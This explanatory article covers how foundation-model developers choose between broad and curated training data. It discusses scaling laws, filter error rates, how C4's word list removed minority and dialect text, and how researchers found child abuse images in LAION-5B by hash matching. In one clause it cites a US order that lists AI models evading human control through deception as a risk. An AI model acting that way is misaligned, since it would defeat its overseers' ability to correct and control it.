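# Dual-purpose foundation models and the choice between broad and curated training data

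## Why general-purpose models are trained on almost everything

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad collection of data and then adapted, by its developer or others, to many different tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. Its early examples were BERT and GPT-3, which work on text, and CLIP, which matches images with captions. "General-purpose model" means much the same thing, and today's chatbots and coding assistants are built on such models.

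Much of the training data comes from the public web, and developers must choose whether to use nearly all of it or only a selection. Broad data cover more subjects and more kinds of people, but they also include abuse, pornography and instructions for doing harm. Curation, the deliberate selection of training data, can exclude some of that material, but it usually excludes other material too.

### From one task to many

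When a team builds a model for a single task, the task determines which data to include and which to leave out. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt et al., 2024) uses speech recognition as an example. The team collects recordings of spoken sentences, and people transcribe each one. These transcripts are the labels, and training adjusts the model to bring its output as close to them as possible. The task also determines what counts as a mistake, and the team can check whether the model works in its intended setting by testing it on recordings from there.

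Labelling data takes labour and costs money, so labelled datasets stay fairly small. *Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022) compares ImageNet-1k, a labelled set of about one million pictures in 1,000 categories, with the 400 million captioned internet images used to train CLIP. CLIP matched the performance of systems trained on ImageNet's labels without training on any ImageNet pictures.

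Foundation models avoid the need for labelling through self-supervision, in which the training procedure turns raw data into exercises, such as filling in a hidden word. Most current language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Text in any language and on any subject can be used for this. Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining. In post-training, the developer then shapes how the model behaves, for example so that it answers questions and refuses some requests. The developer, or anyone else who has the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), can also fine-tune the finished model by training it further on a smaller dataset. Often a specific task is set only at this point, long after pretraining.

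Engineers of automated vehicles describe the conditions in which the vehicle must work and search that description for weak spots. Mock and colleagues consider it practically impossible to write an equivalent description for a foundation model, because nobody can list its possible inputs. The context of use is also hard to define. Developers of a foundation model therefore lack both kinds of information that the speech-recognition team used to decide what data to collect.

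### What "dual-purpose" means

People use "dual-purpose" loosely. In the broad sense, a model or a piece of training material is dual-purpose when it serves both wanted and unwanted ends. For example, a description of a software flaw helps people repair it or exploit it. Generality makes the problem worse. Bommasani and colleagues warn that it raises the risk of unintended uses.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave a similar phrase, "dual-use foundation model", a much narrower legal meaning. The *Glossary* of NTIA, the federal agency for telecommunications and information policy, reproduces the wording. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally using self-supervision, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk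 to security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The order's examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria qualified even if the finished product had safeguards.

That definition excludes small models, however dangerous the knowledge they contain, and does not cover unfair treatment of groups of people, which is one of the main reasons for caring about training data. NTIA also points out that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities in this sense.

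President Trump rescinded the order that the term comes from on January 20, 2025, and a later order in the Federal Register (2025) told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI uses a different term, "covered frontier model". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the new order did not define that term and gave agencies until August 1 to define it based on a model's cyber capabilities.

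### Why developers want breadth

The simplest reason is that developers do not know what people will use the model for. GPT-3's users found that they could give it a new task just by describing the task in words, an ability its developers had neither trained for nor anticipated. Developers who leave a subject out of the data therefore risk leaving out something a later user will need.

Selecting training data helps when the target tasks are known. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports this result, and one of its methods keeps only the top-ranked tenth of a large web corpus. But this requires choosing the tasks first, and a general-purpose model has no natural list of them.

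A further reason is that prediction error falls in a regular way as the amount of data grows. The usual measure is the loss, a number that is lower the better a model predicts text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

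$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. The researchers estimate $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the training runs. "Power law" refers to the shape of the last two terms. For example, every doubling of $D$ shrinks $B/D^{\beta}$ by the same fraction.

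The first published constants were off because the original team's software stopped its search too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and could not reproduce the fit. Their corrected values are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$ ($\beta$ was originally 0.2849). With the corrected exponent, doubling the data cuts the data term by about 22%, and halving the term takes nearly seven times as much data. Returns diminish but never reach zero, so under the formula more data always helps.

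The corrected formula also accounts for a result that changed how developers spend their computing budgets. Hoffmann's team compared Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, with Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size that they trained on more than four times as many tokens for about the same amount of computation. Putting the two sets of numbers into the formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
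|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla loses a little by being smaller than Gopher but gains more from the extra text. In tests, it outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tasks. Earlier guidance was to put most of any new computing power into bigger models. With ten times the computing power, the model would be 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

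Many developers now go well past that ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that a developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on far more data, because it costs less to run. The smaller of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 284 billion parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, or over 110 per parameter. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 each year.

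*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models because their slope differs between training regimes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but becomes less accurate as it is used to predict runs increasingly larger than those it was fitted to. The corpora of 2026 are far larger than the original range, which ended at 500 billion tokens.

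$D$ also counts all tokens alike. Besiroglu's team cite work in which better data lowered the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, and *Fast and Simplex* (2025) describes the supply of sufficiently good tokens as an emerging bottleneck. So the scaling law is a reason to want more data of a given kind, but it gives no estimate of what a developer loses by dropping a particular kind.

Loss is an average over all the text, so it mostly reflects common material and can hide how well a model handles rare subjects. Most subjects, languages and places belong to the long tail, where each appears seldom but together they make up a great deal of the text. Suppose one document in a million deals with a small town's history. A corpus of a billion documents then contains about a thousand of them, and a random 1% sample contains about ten. The sample might be enough for learning everyday English but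 nearly useless for learning about the town.

The amount of available text varies widely between languages. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for the software that cuts text into tokens, builds a training mix with 30 languages besides its main English portion. The mix has 266 times as much Russian as Tamil, a gap left in place because most real datasets have similar ones. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model for the 24 official EU languages and 11 others, built by a group of mostly European institutions arguing that existing open models serve European languages poorly. DeepSeek enlarged the multilingual part of its corpus to capture more "long-tail knowledge across different cultures". Google researchers found a similar need for images. Training on a dataset of 100 billion images improved results for rarer cultures even after scores on standard tests had nearly stopped improving.

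### Why breadth makes selection hard

This breadth also leaves a developer with more text than any staff could read. The DeepSeek-V4 corpus holds more than 32 trillion tokens, or about 32 billion documents if the average document is a thousand tokens long. The raw supply is even larger. By Epoch AI's count, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering.

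Filtering out harmful text is harder when a model covers many languages. A harmless word in one language can be an insult in another, so each language needs its own list of forbidden words. Software that learns to recognise harmful text needs examples in every language, and the languages with the least text offer the fewest. Someone who can read the language also has to check the results. For a model like EuroLLM, this work has to be done for 35 languages, and the results are worst for those with the least text.

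Even in one language, it may not be possible to tell from the words alone whether a text is harmful. A racial slur can appear in a threat, in the court judgment that convicts the person who made it, and in a memoir by someone who was the target of such abuse. Some laboratory protocols are equally useful for vaccine research and weapons research. A model must be trained on examples of abuse if it is to help moderators recognise it. Whether a document in the training data leads to harm depends on who uses the model and for what, but the developer has to decide whether to include it years before knowing either.

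People also disagree about what is acceptable. Some parents welcome frank sexual-health advice for teenagers, while others are outraged by it. When a model has a single purpose, that purpose helps to settle these disagreements. Mock and colleagues observe that a system for granting loans has to meet high standards of fairness while one that inspects factory parts typically does not, and that a developer weighs conflicting requirements by the purpose of the application. The developer of a foundation model has no single purpose to guide this weighing, yet its filter imposes one answer on every later user. Bommasani and colleagues complained in 2021 that developers chose training data by "unspecified or unclear principles", and the lack of a single purpose is probably part of the reason.

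All this makes it hard to select data carefully, but developers still filter it. DeepSeek removes machine-generated and templated web pages and prioritizes scientific papers and technical reports. In practice, "almost everything" means the data that remains after automatic filtering.

### Filters and the two errors they make

The simplest way to sort training data is by source, for example by keeping an encyclopedia and leaving out a gossip forum. A blocklist filters individual documents, removing or sending for further checks any that contain a listed word or come from a listed site. It takes almost no computation to run, but it ignores context.

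A classifier is a small model that scores every document or image, for instance on how closely it resembles known hate speech, and the developer removes items that score above a chosen threshold. It can take some account of context, as far as its training examples allow. Quality filters use similar methods to select better training material, keeping text that resembles a chosen reference set or images that match their captions. They can also remove harmful material, as well as writing by people whose style differs from the reference set. Developers often run several of these filters in sequence, starting with those that need little compute.

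Every filter keeps some items it should remove and removes some it should keep. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter removes, precision is the share of removed items that are harmful, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter removes. Lowering a classifier's threshold raises recall but also removes more harmless text, and raising the threshold does the opposite.

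Suppose a corpus has one billion documents, of which 0.1% are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (1 million) | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmless (999 million) | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 |

The filter leaves 50,000 harmful documents in the corpus and removes about 10 million harmless ones. Its precision is 950,000 divided by 10,940,000, or 8.7%, so more than nine in ten of the documents it removes are harmless.

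The filter's precision is low more because harmful documents are rare than because the filter is weak. If 10% of the documents were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of about 91%. When only one in a thousand is harmful, even a small error rate on the harmless documents means that those flagged by mistake far outnumber the harmful ones caught. The material developers most want to keep out, such as serious weapons knowledge, is probably even rarer.

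The harm from the 50,000 harmful documents that remain depends on what they contain. The share of harmful documents has dropped from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000, which may be enough for ordinary insults but may not be for instructions that are dangerous even if only a few good copies remain.

Human readers cannot replace the filter. At one document a minute, reading a billion documents would take over 8,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. Reading only the 10.94 million documents that the filter flags would take about 91 working years, which a large company could pay for. That would recover most of the harmless documents that were flagged, but it would not find any of the 50,000 that the filter missed, since those never reach the readers.

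The false positives and true hits together make up only 1.1% of the corpus, and by Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent, removing that much text raises the data term by about 0.4%, far too little to notice. But a filter's mistakes are concentrated in text that resembles its target, such as sexual-health advice, reports of hate crimes or papers on infectious disease. If all 10 million harmless removals came from a subject with 20 million documents, that subject would lose half its material while the average loss barely changed.

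## The C4 web corpus: whose text the filters removed

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages that Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google built to train a language model called T5. One of its filters used a list of banned words, and the corpus is available both with and without that filter. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and found that the filter removed text by and about minorities at unusually high rates.

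### How Google built C4

Raffel's team filtered the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl with a series of simple rules. They dropped lines that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, and pages that a language-identification program gave less than a 0.99 probability of being in English. They also dropped any page containing a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

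The list was originally made to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Blocking a harmless word there matters little, because the user can still type it, but in C4 a single match removed the whole page. The entries include "sex" and "porn" as well as racist and homophobic slurs.

Dodge and colleagues released three versions of the corpus:

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
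|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every rule except the banned-word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Final C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed about 30 million pages, or 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word. If every 400 tokens of ordinary prose had a 2% chance of containing one, a 4,000-token article would have an 18% chance.

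The other rules removed far more text, about 86% of the tokens, but Dodge and colleagues examined only the banned-word list for its effect on groups of people.

### What the list removed

Dodge's team sorted a random 100,000 of the pages the list removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care, and some consisted of hate speech. Much of what the list removed was therefore harmless, though the clusters are too coarse to give an exact figure.

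The team then searched for 22 kinds of identity terms and measured how strongly each went together with removal. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{p(\text{term and removal})}{p(\text{term})\;p(\text{removal})}$$

C4's blocklist removed pages with terms for sexual orientation at the highest rates, above those for pages with terms for race and ethnicity. "Heterosexual" was among these terms, which suggests that the list caught pages about sexuality in general, and that gay and lesbian people lost more because pages about them mention sexuality more often.

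Dodge and colleagues also read random samples of 50 removed pages. Of those mentioning "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, and of those mentioning "gay", 36% were neither. So most of these pages were the kind of material the filter was meant to remove. The samples are small, so the true figure for "gay" could be from about a quarter to a half.

The dialect results are the best known. Dodge's team could not identify who had written each page, so they estimated its dialect with a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census figures for race and ethnicity. The list removed 42% of the pages the model labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned English.

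Later work casts some doubt on what the 42% measures. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran the same dialect model on C4 and asked three native speakers of African American English to read 1,054 of the texts it had selected. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne, so some of the 42% is probably spam.

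The bias remains, though. Deas and colleagues also used a program to detect grammatical features of African American English, and every feature it looked for was rarer after the list was applied. The most common feature beforehand, leaving out "is" as in "he running", was far less common afterwards. The list also removed a good deal of text that the readers considered stereotyped or unfit for a model to produce, although they barely agreed on which texts those were.

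The list explains little of C4's shortage of African American English. By Deas and colleagues' counts, the dialect makes up 0.07% of C4's pages and would make up 0.11% if the list had not been used. Most of the shortage arises earlier, in what Common Crawl collects and perhaps in the language filter. C4 also represents countries unevenly. Dodge and colleagues estimate that for every 100 C4 pages hosted in the United States, 3.4 are hosted in India and 0.03 in Nigeria, though many sites use servers abroad.

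### Why harmless text matches

Filtering by a word list doesn't account for context. "Same-sex marriage" contains a listed word, which is probably why the filter removed pages about marriage law. The filter also can't distinguish a slur used as an attack from the same slur reclaimed by members of the group it targets. Dodge and colleagues cite evidence that people find one such word less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. Hateful text that avoids the listed words still gets through.

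Toxicity classifiers can have the same effect. They learn whatever distinguishes text that people labelled toxic from the rest. If a group's name appears mostly in abusive examples, the name alone raises the score. A dialect's ordinary words can also raise it if the labellers hear the dialect as rude. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, cite evidence that scores from Perspective API, a widely used classifier, align with the attitudes of annotators who tend to perceive African American dialects as more toxic.

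Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to perform poorly on text from and about the affected groups, but they did not train any models to check.

### Seven filters compared

C4's list is one method among many. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight kinds of strategy for keeping harmful material out of pretraining data:

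| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only established collections | BERT, trained on Wikipedia and books |
| Document seeding | Follow a rule for picking pages | OpenWebText, built from links with at least three upvotes on Reddit |
| Quality-based | Keep pages that resemble a reference set | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that scores as toxic | Dolma, the corpus for OLMo |
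| Rule-based | Drop text containing listed words | C4 |
| URL blacklist | Drop whole websites | RefinedWeb, the corpus for Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Have people choose sources or write and check text | ROOTS, the corpus for BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Follow the developer's own internal policy | Gemini |

Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of such filtering for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They also found that developers published their filters for a time after critics drew attention to web data in 2021, but then mostly stopped and relied more on post-training.

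They then tested seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, each with about 103,000 English documents. Software found people's names in the text and linked them to Wikidata, a public database, which supplied each person's gender and origin. The label "post-colonial" covers people with origins in formerly colonised countries, including minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. An average sample had about 128,000 mentions. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

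| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mentions before filtering* | *85,276* | *15,272* | *22,185* | *5,292* |
| C4's banned-word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
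| Quality filter, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText as reference | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. This holds for C4's list and two of the three toxicity classifiers, which remove mentions of women at roughly two to four times the rate for men of the same origin. The evidence is weaker for the other two harm filters. Hatebase removes a larger share of mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women, and Perspective API removes 0.11% of mentions of both post-colonial women and post-colonial men.

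The conclusion is wrong for the quality filters, which remove by far the most text. Multiplying the removal rates by the number of mentions shows that C4's list removes about 1,100 mentions of women per sample and the OpenWebText filter about 9,100. But the OpenWebText filter removes an even larger proportion of the mentions of men. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering, 21.2% after C4's list and 24.7% after the OpenWebText filter. Using both would probably leave a much smaller corpus in which women account for a higher share of mentions than in the raw web.

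Stranisci and Hardmeier set the quality filters aside because these filters are poor at removing harmful text, so the losses among men cannot be a side effect of harm reduction. The reason for the losses doesn't matter for representation, though, because a model cannot learn from a sentence that is missing from its training data.

The evidence on this point is worse for quality filters than the paper makes it sound. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore raised the flagged sentences' share of the corpus, the OpenWebText filter by about a quarter.

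Some of the gap between men and women may also come from filters doing what their makers intended. Among Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. Among post-colonial women whose mentions were removed, "model" moved into the top five. The men whose mentions were removed had much the same occupations as men in general. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such material isn't necessarily bad, but it does remove particular groups of women from the data.

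A developer's choice of filter also greatly affects which text is flagged. The most frequent matches for C4's list were sexual words, while those for Hatebase, a lexicon of racist and misogynist terms, included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". Of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged, profanity-check also flagged only 35.8%.

These results are not directly comparable with those from C4. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists to single sentences, whereas C4's filter removed whole pages, so the percentages in the table probably understate how much the same list removed from C4. They also counted only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, and counted the people a text mentions, not the people who wrote it.

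In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined general mentions of gender and region as well as named people. They report that filters flag transgender people and women too often. Among the four pretraining filters they tested, this was mainly true of C4's list, which flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). Hatebase and Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged a slightly smaller share of transgender mentions than of cisgender ones, and the fourth filter flagged almost nothing in either group.

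The figures for C4's list cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Among those sentences, C4's list usually flagged the ones about transgender people. The figures do not show that the list would remove three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people, or even that such sentences are more likely than others to be flagged by any of the filters.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One of these, flagged only by Dolma's classifier, describes how doctors examine a wart. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the share of harmless text among all flagged sentences may be lower. The students sometimes disagreed about what to keep. For advertisements by sex workers, their reasons included the harm of treating women as commodities and the harm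 of making sex workers invisible.

### Which English counts as high quality

Quality filters remove so much text that their criteria matter more than a word list's. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that these filters improve a model's scores on downstream tasks without necessarily making it better at predicting the reference texts.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description, with Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as the reference set. They ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they are all the same kind of writing and because census data describe the area around each school.

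Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect is small on its own. The average score, which runs from 0 to 100%, rises by one percentage point when home values double, when the share of adults with degrees goes up by 17 points, or when the urban share of the population goes up by 14 points. The effects add up, so the regression predicts a score about 11 points higher for a school in a fully urban county, where 60% of adults nearby have degrees and the median home costs $800,000, than for one in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. However, all the school and area characteristics together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

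Topic had much larger effects. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. The regression on schools did not control for topic, so some of the difference between rich and poor areas may come from what students write about.

The scores had little to do with how people usually judge quality. News sites scored about the same whether their records for accuracy were good or bad. For essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' grade did. Among Pulitzer Prize winners, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because every way of selecting text favours some people's language.

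They also point out that men write most of the reference texts and that Wikipedia covers men more. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that a filter built on those texts disfavoured mentions of men, the opposite of what one might expect, and they don't explain why. A reference set's bias may not carry over directly to the text that the filter keeps.

The evidence on dialect is also mixed. Deas and colleagues ran 16 recent filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 gave African American English lower scores than White mainstream English. Of the three exceptions, two used Wikipedia as a reference. Most of the filters also scored transcripts of everyday conversation in African American English above tweets and hip-hop lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. The dialect makes up 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, a large web corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, its strictly filtered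 educational counterpart, or about a thirtieth as much. C4's banned-word list cut the dialect's share by about a third. Educational pages contain little dialect anyway, so unfair filtering doesn't explain all of the drop in FineWeb-Edu, but a model trained on those pages will have almost no examples of the dialect.

Language identification can remove text before any of these filters run. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to study how filters affect English web text. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite it as evidence that language filters can exclude people who speak non-standard varieties of English. C4's language filter is strict, requiring 99% certainty that a page is English.

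### Remedies

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web data. Without a blocklist, C4 would have kept the medical and legal pages, but also the pornography, so a developer who drops the list needs another way to remove the pornography.

One option is to classify pages by the writer's intent. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) separate "topical" pages about harmful subjects from "toxic" ones, and they built a filter called HarmFormer on this distinction. This addresses the confusion between mentioning abuse and committing it. Whether the filter treats dialects and minority groups more fairly would need a separate test, because its training labels could still carry the biases of the people or models that produced them.

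Measuring a filter's errors by group before using it takes little effort by comparison. Dolma's developers checked their toxicity classifier on several English dialects, which Stranisci and Hardmeier call a rare exception. Stranisci and colleagues propose that anyone who releases a word list should also publish how often it flags each identity group, and that developers should consult members of those groups about how the data represent them.

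In the 2026 version of their paper, Stranisci and Hardmeier suggest using filters to guide human reviewers, not to delete text automatically. Reading all 30 million pages removed from C4, at one a minute, would take about 250 working years. Reviewing samples from each topic cluster would have taken far less time and still revealed the pages on medicine and infant care.

Other researchers try to correct the finished model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English (2026)* gives the example of a tweet that begins "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five of six open-weight models favored the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The researchers tried to reduce this bias with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs.

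Better filters alone would probably not close the gap between dialects. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared texts with the same meaning in different English dialects and found unequal treatment in tokenization, pretraining, post-training and use. Replacing the usual tokens with single characters did not remove the differences in accuracy.

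## LAION-5B: illegal and hateful content in a dataset too large to inspect

LAION-5B is a list of links to 5.85 billion images on the public web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. LAION left most offensive material in and tagged it so users could decide what to remove, whereas Google's filter for C4 deleted every page that contained a word on its blocklist. In December 2023, a Stanford researcher reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the dataset.

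### How LAION assembled the dataset

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B by searching Common Crawl for images with alt-text, the description that a screen reader reads aloud to a blind user. Their software downloaded each image, discarded very small files and very short captions, and used OpenAI's CLIP model to check whether the image and caption matched.

CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers, $\mathbf{v}$, and a caption into another, $\mathbf{t}$. Its training pushes the lists for matching pairs to point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

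$$\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}) = \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert}$$

LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. Of the remaining pairs, 2.32 billion had English captions, 2.26 billion had captions in other languages, and 1.27 billion had captions in no identifiable language, often just the name of a product or place.

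A high score means only that the caption fits the picture, so an abusive image with an accurate caption can pass. LAION therefore also used CLIP to look for illegal images and remove them. For other offensive material, it relied on automatic tags. One classifier scored each image from 0 to 1 for sexual content, and another tagged other disturbing content, such as scenes of harm or degradation. The first flagged about 3% of images. As with C4, the dataset was far too large for people to check the results by eye.

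Schuhmann and colleagues gave several reasons for publishing the dataset. OpenAI and Google had kept their image datasets private, which confined research to a few companies and prevented outsiders from finding the causes of a model's faults. People who study curation also need uncurated data, and different users need to remove different things. The team recommended the dataset only for academic research and advised against using it in deployed products without careful study. Companies used it in products anyway. Stability AI, which helped pay for the dataset, backed Stable Diffusion, whose early versions became widely used public tools.

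### How Thiel searched for images he could not look at

Publication let outsiders audit the dataset, but the law bars researchers from searching for child abuse images, and anyone who comes across one may have to report it. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that people had shared anecdotes about such images for some time but no one had measured the problem. He began work in September 2023, after an outside party reported suspicious material and could not get anyone to act.

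Thiel mainly used hash matching. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file to identify it. Child-protection organisations keep the hashes of images their staff have confirmed as abuse, so a computer can recognise a known image without anyone looking at it again. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single pixel gives a completely different code. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image.

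*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), partly by hash matching. Thiel started with the images that LAION's own classifier had scored as most sexual and sent their links to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may legally view such material, examined the matches. Thiel then searched for images with CLIP vectors similar to those of the confirmed images, which gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA.

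To find abuse images not yet in any database, he ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sent the highest-scoring results to the Canadian centre. He also compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The researchers viewed no abuse content themselves, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

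PhotoDNA accepted five queries a second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion links would take 37 years. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that Thiel's team examined about 32 million entries, which is roughly half of one percent of the total. They found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

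The confirmed images amount to about one in 5.8 million. Even that small a share matters, though it hardly would for most kinds of content, because each image records a crime against a child. Anyone who had downloaded the full dataset probably possessed some of them.

The effect of these images on the models is less certain. In the report, as quoted by 404 Media, Thiel considers some influence likely, especially where the same victim appears repeatedly, but adds that a model can combine "the concepts of sexual activity and children" without having seen such images. The first Stable Diffusion models learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children, so they could probably have produced abuse imagery even if every illegal image had been deleted from their training data. Thiel told Hendrix that removing the bad links was not enough and that future datasets might have to exclude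 explicit material or pictures of children. Either exclusion would remove a large amount of legal material, and excluding pictures of children would also leave a model with much less information about ordinary family life.

### What the search could not find

Hash matching finds only images that someone has already reported and confirmed. Thorn's classifier and the search for similar images let Thiel look for others, but both can miss images, and neither covered the whole dataset. Thiel also began with images that scored high for sexual content, so his search was less likely to find an abuse image that LAION's classifier had rated as safe.

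About 30% of the links Thiel checked no longer worked, so developers who had downloaded the pictures earlier may have trained on abuse images that he could not test. He guessed that the true number was two to five times what he found.

Some sexual images show people whose age nobody can judge from the picture. Thiel also reported many intimate pictures that appeared to have been posted without consent, which he treated as a separate problem. A clean result can also go out of date, because child-protection organisations keep adding hashes. This partly explains how known abuse images ended up on large platforms such as Reddit and X. Platforms usually check pictures when users upload them, so an image can stay online if it arrived before the platform began checking or before its hash entered the database.

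### Withdrawal and the cleaned version

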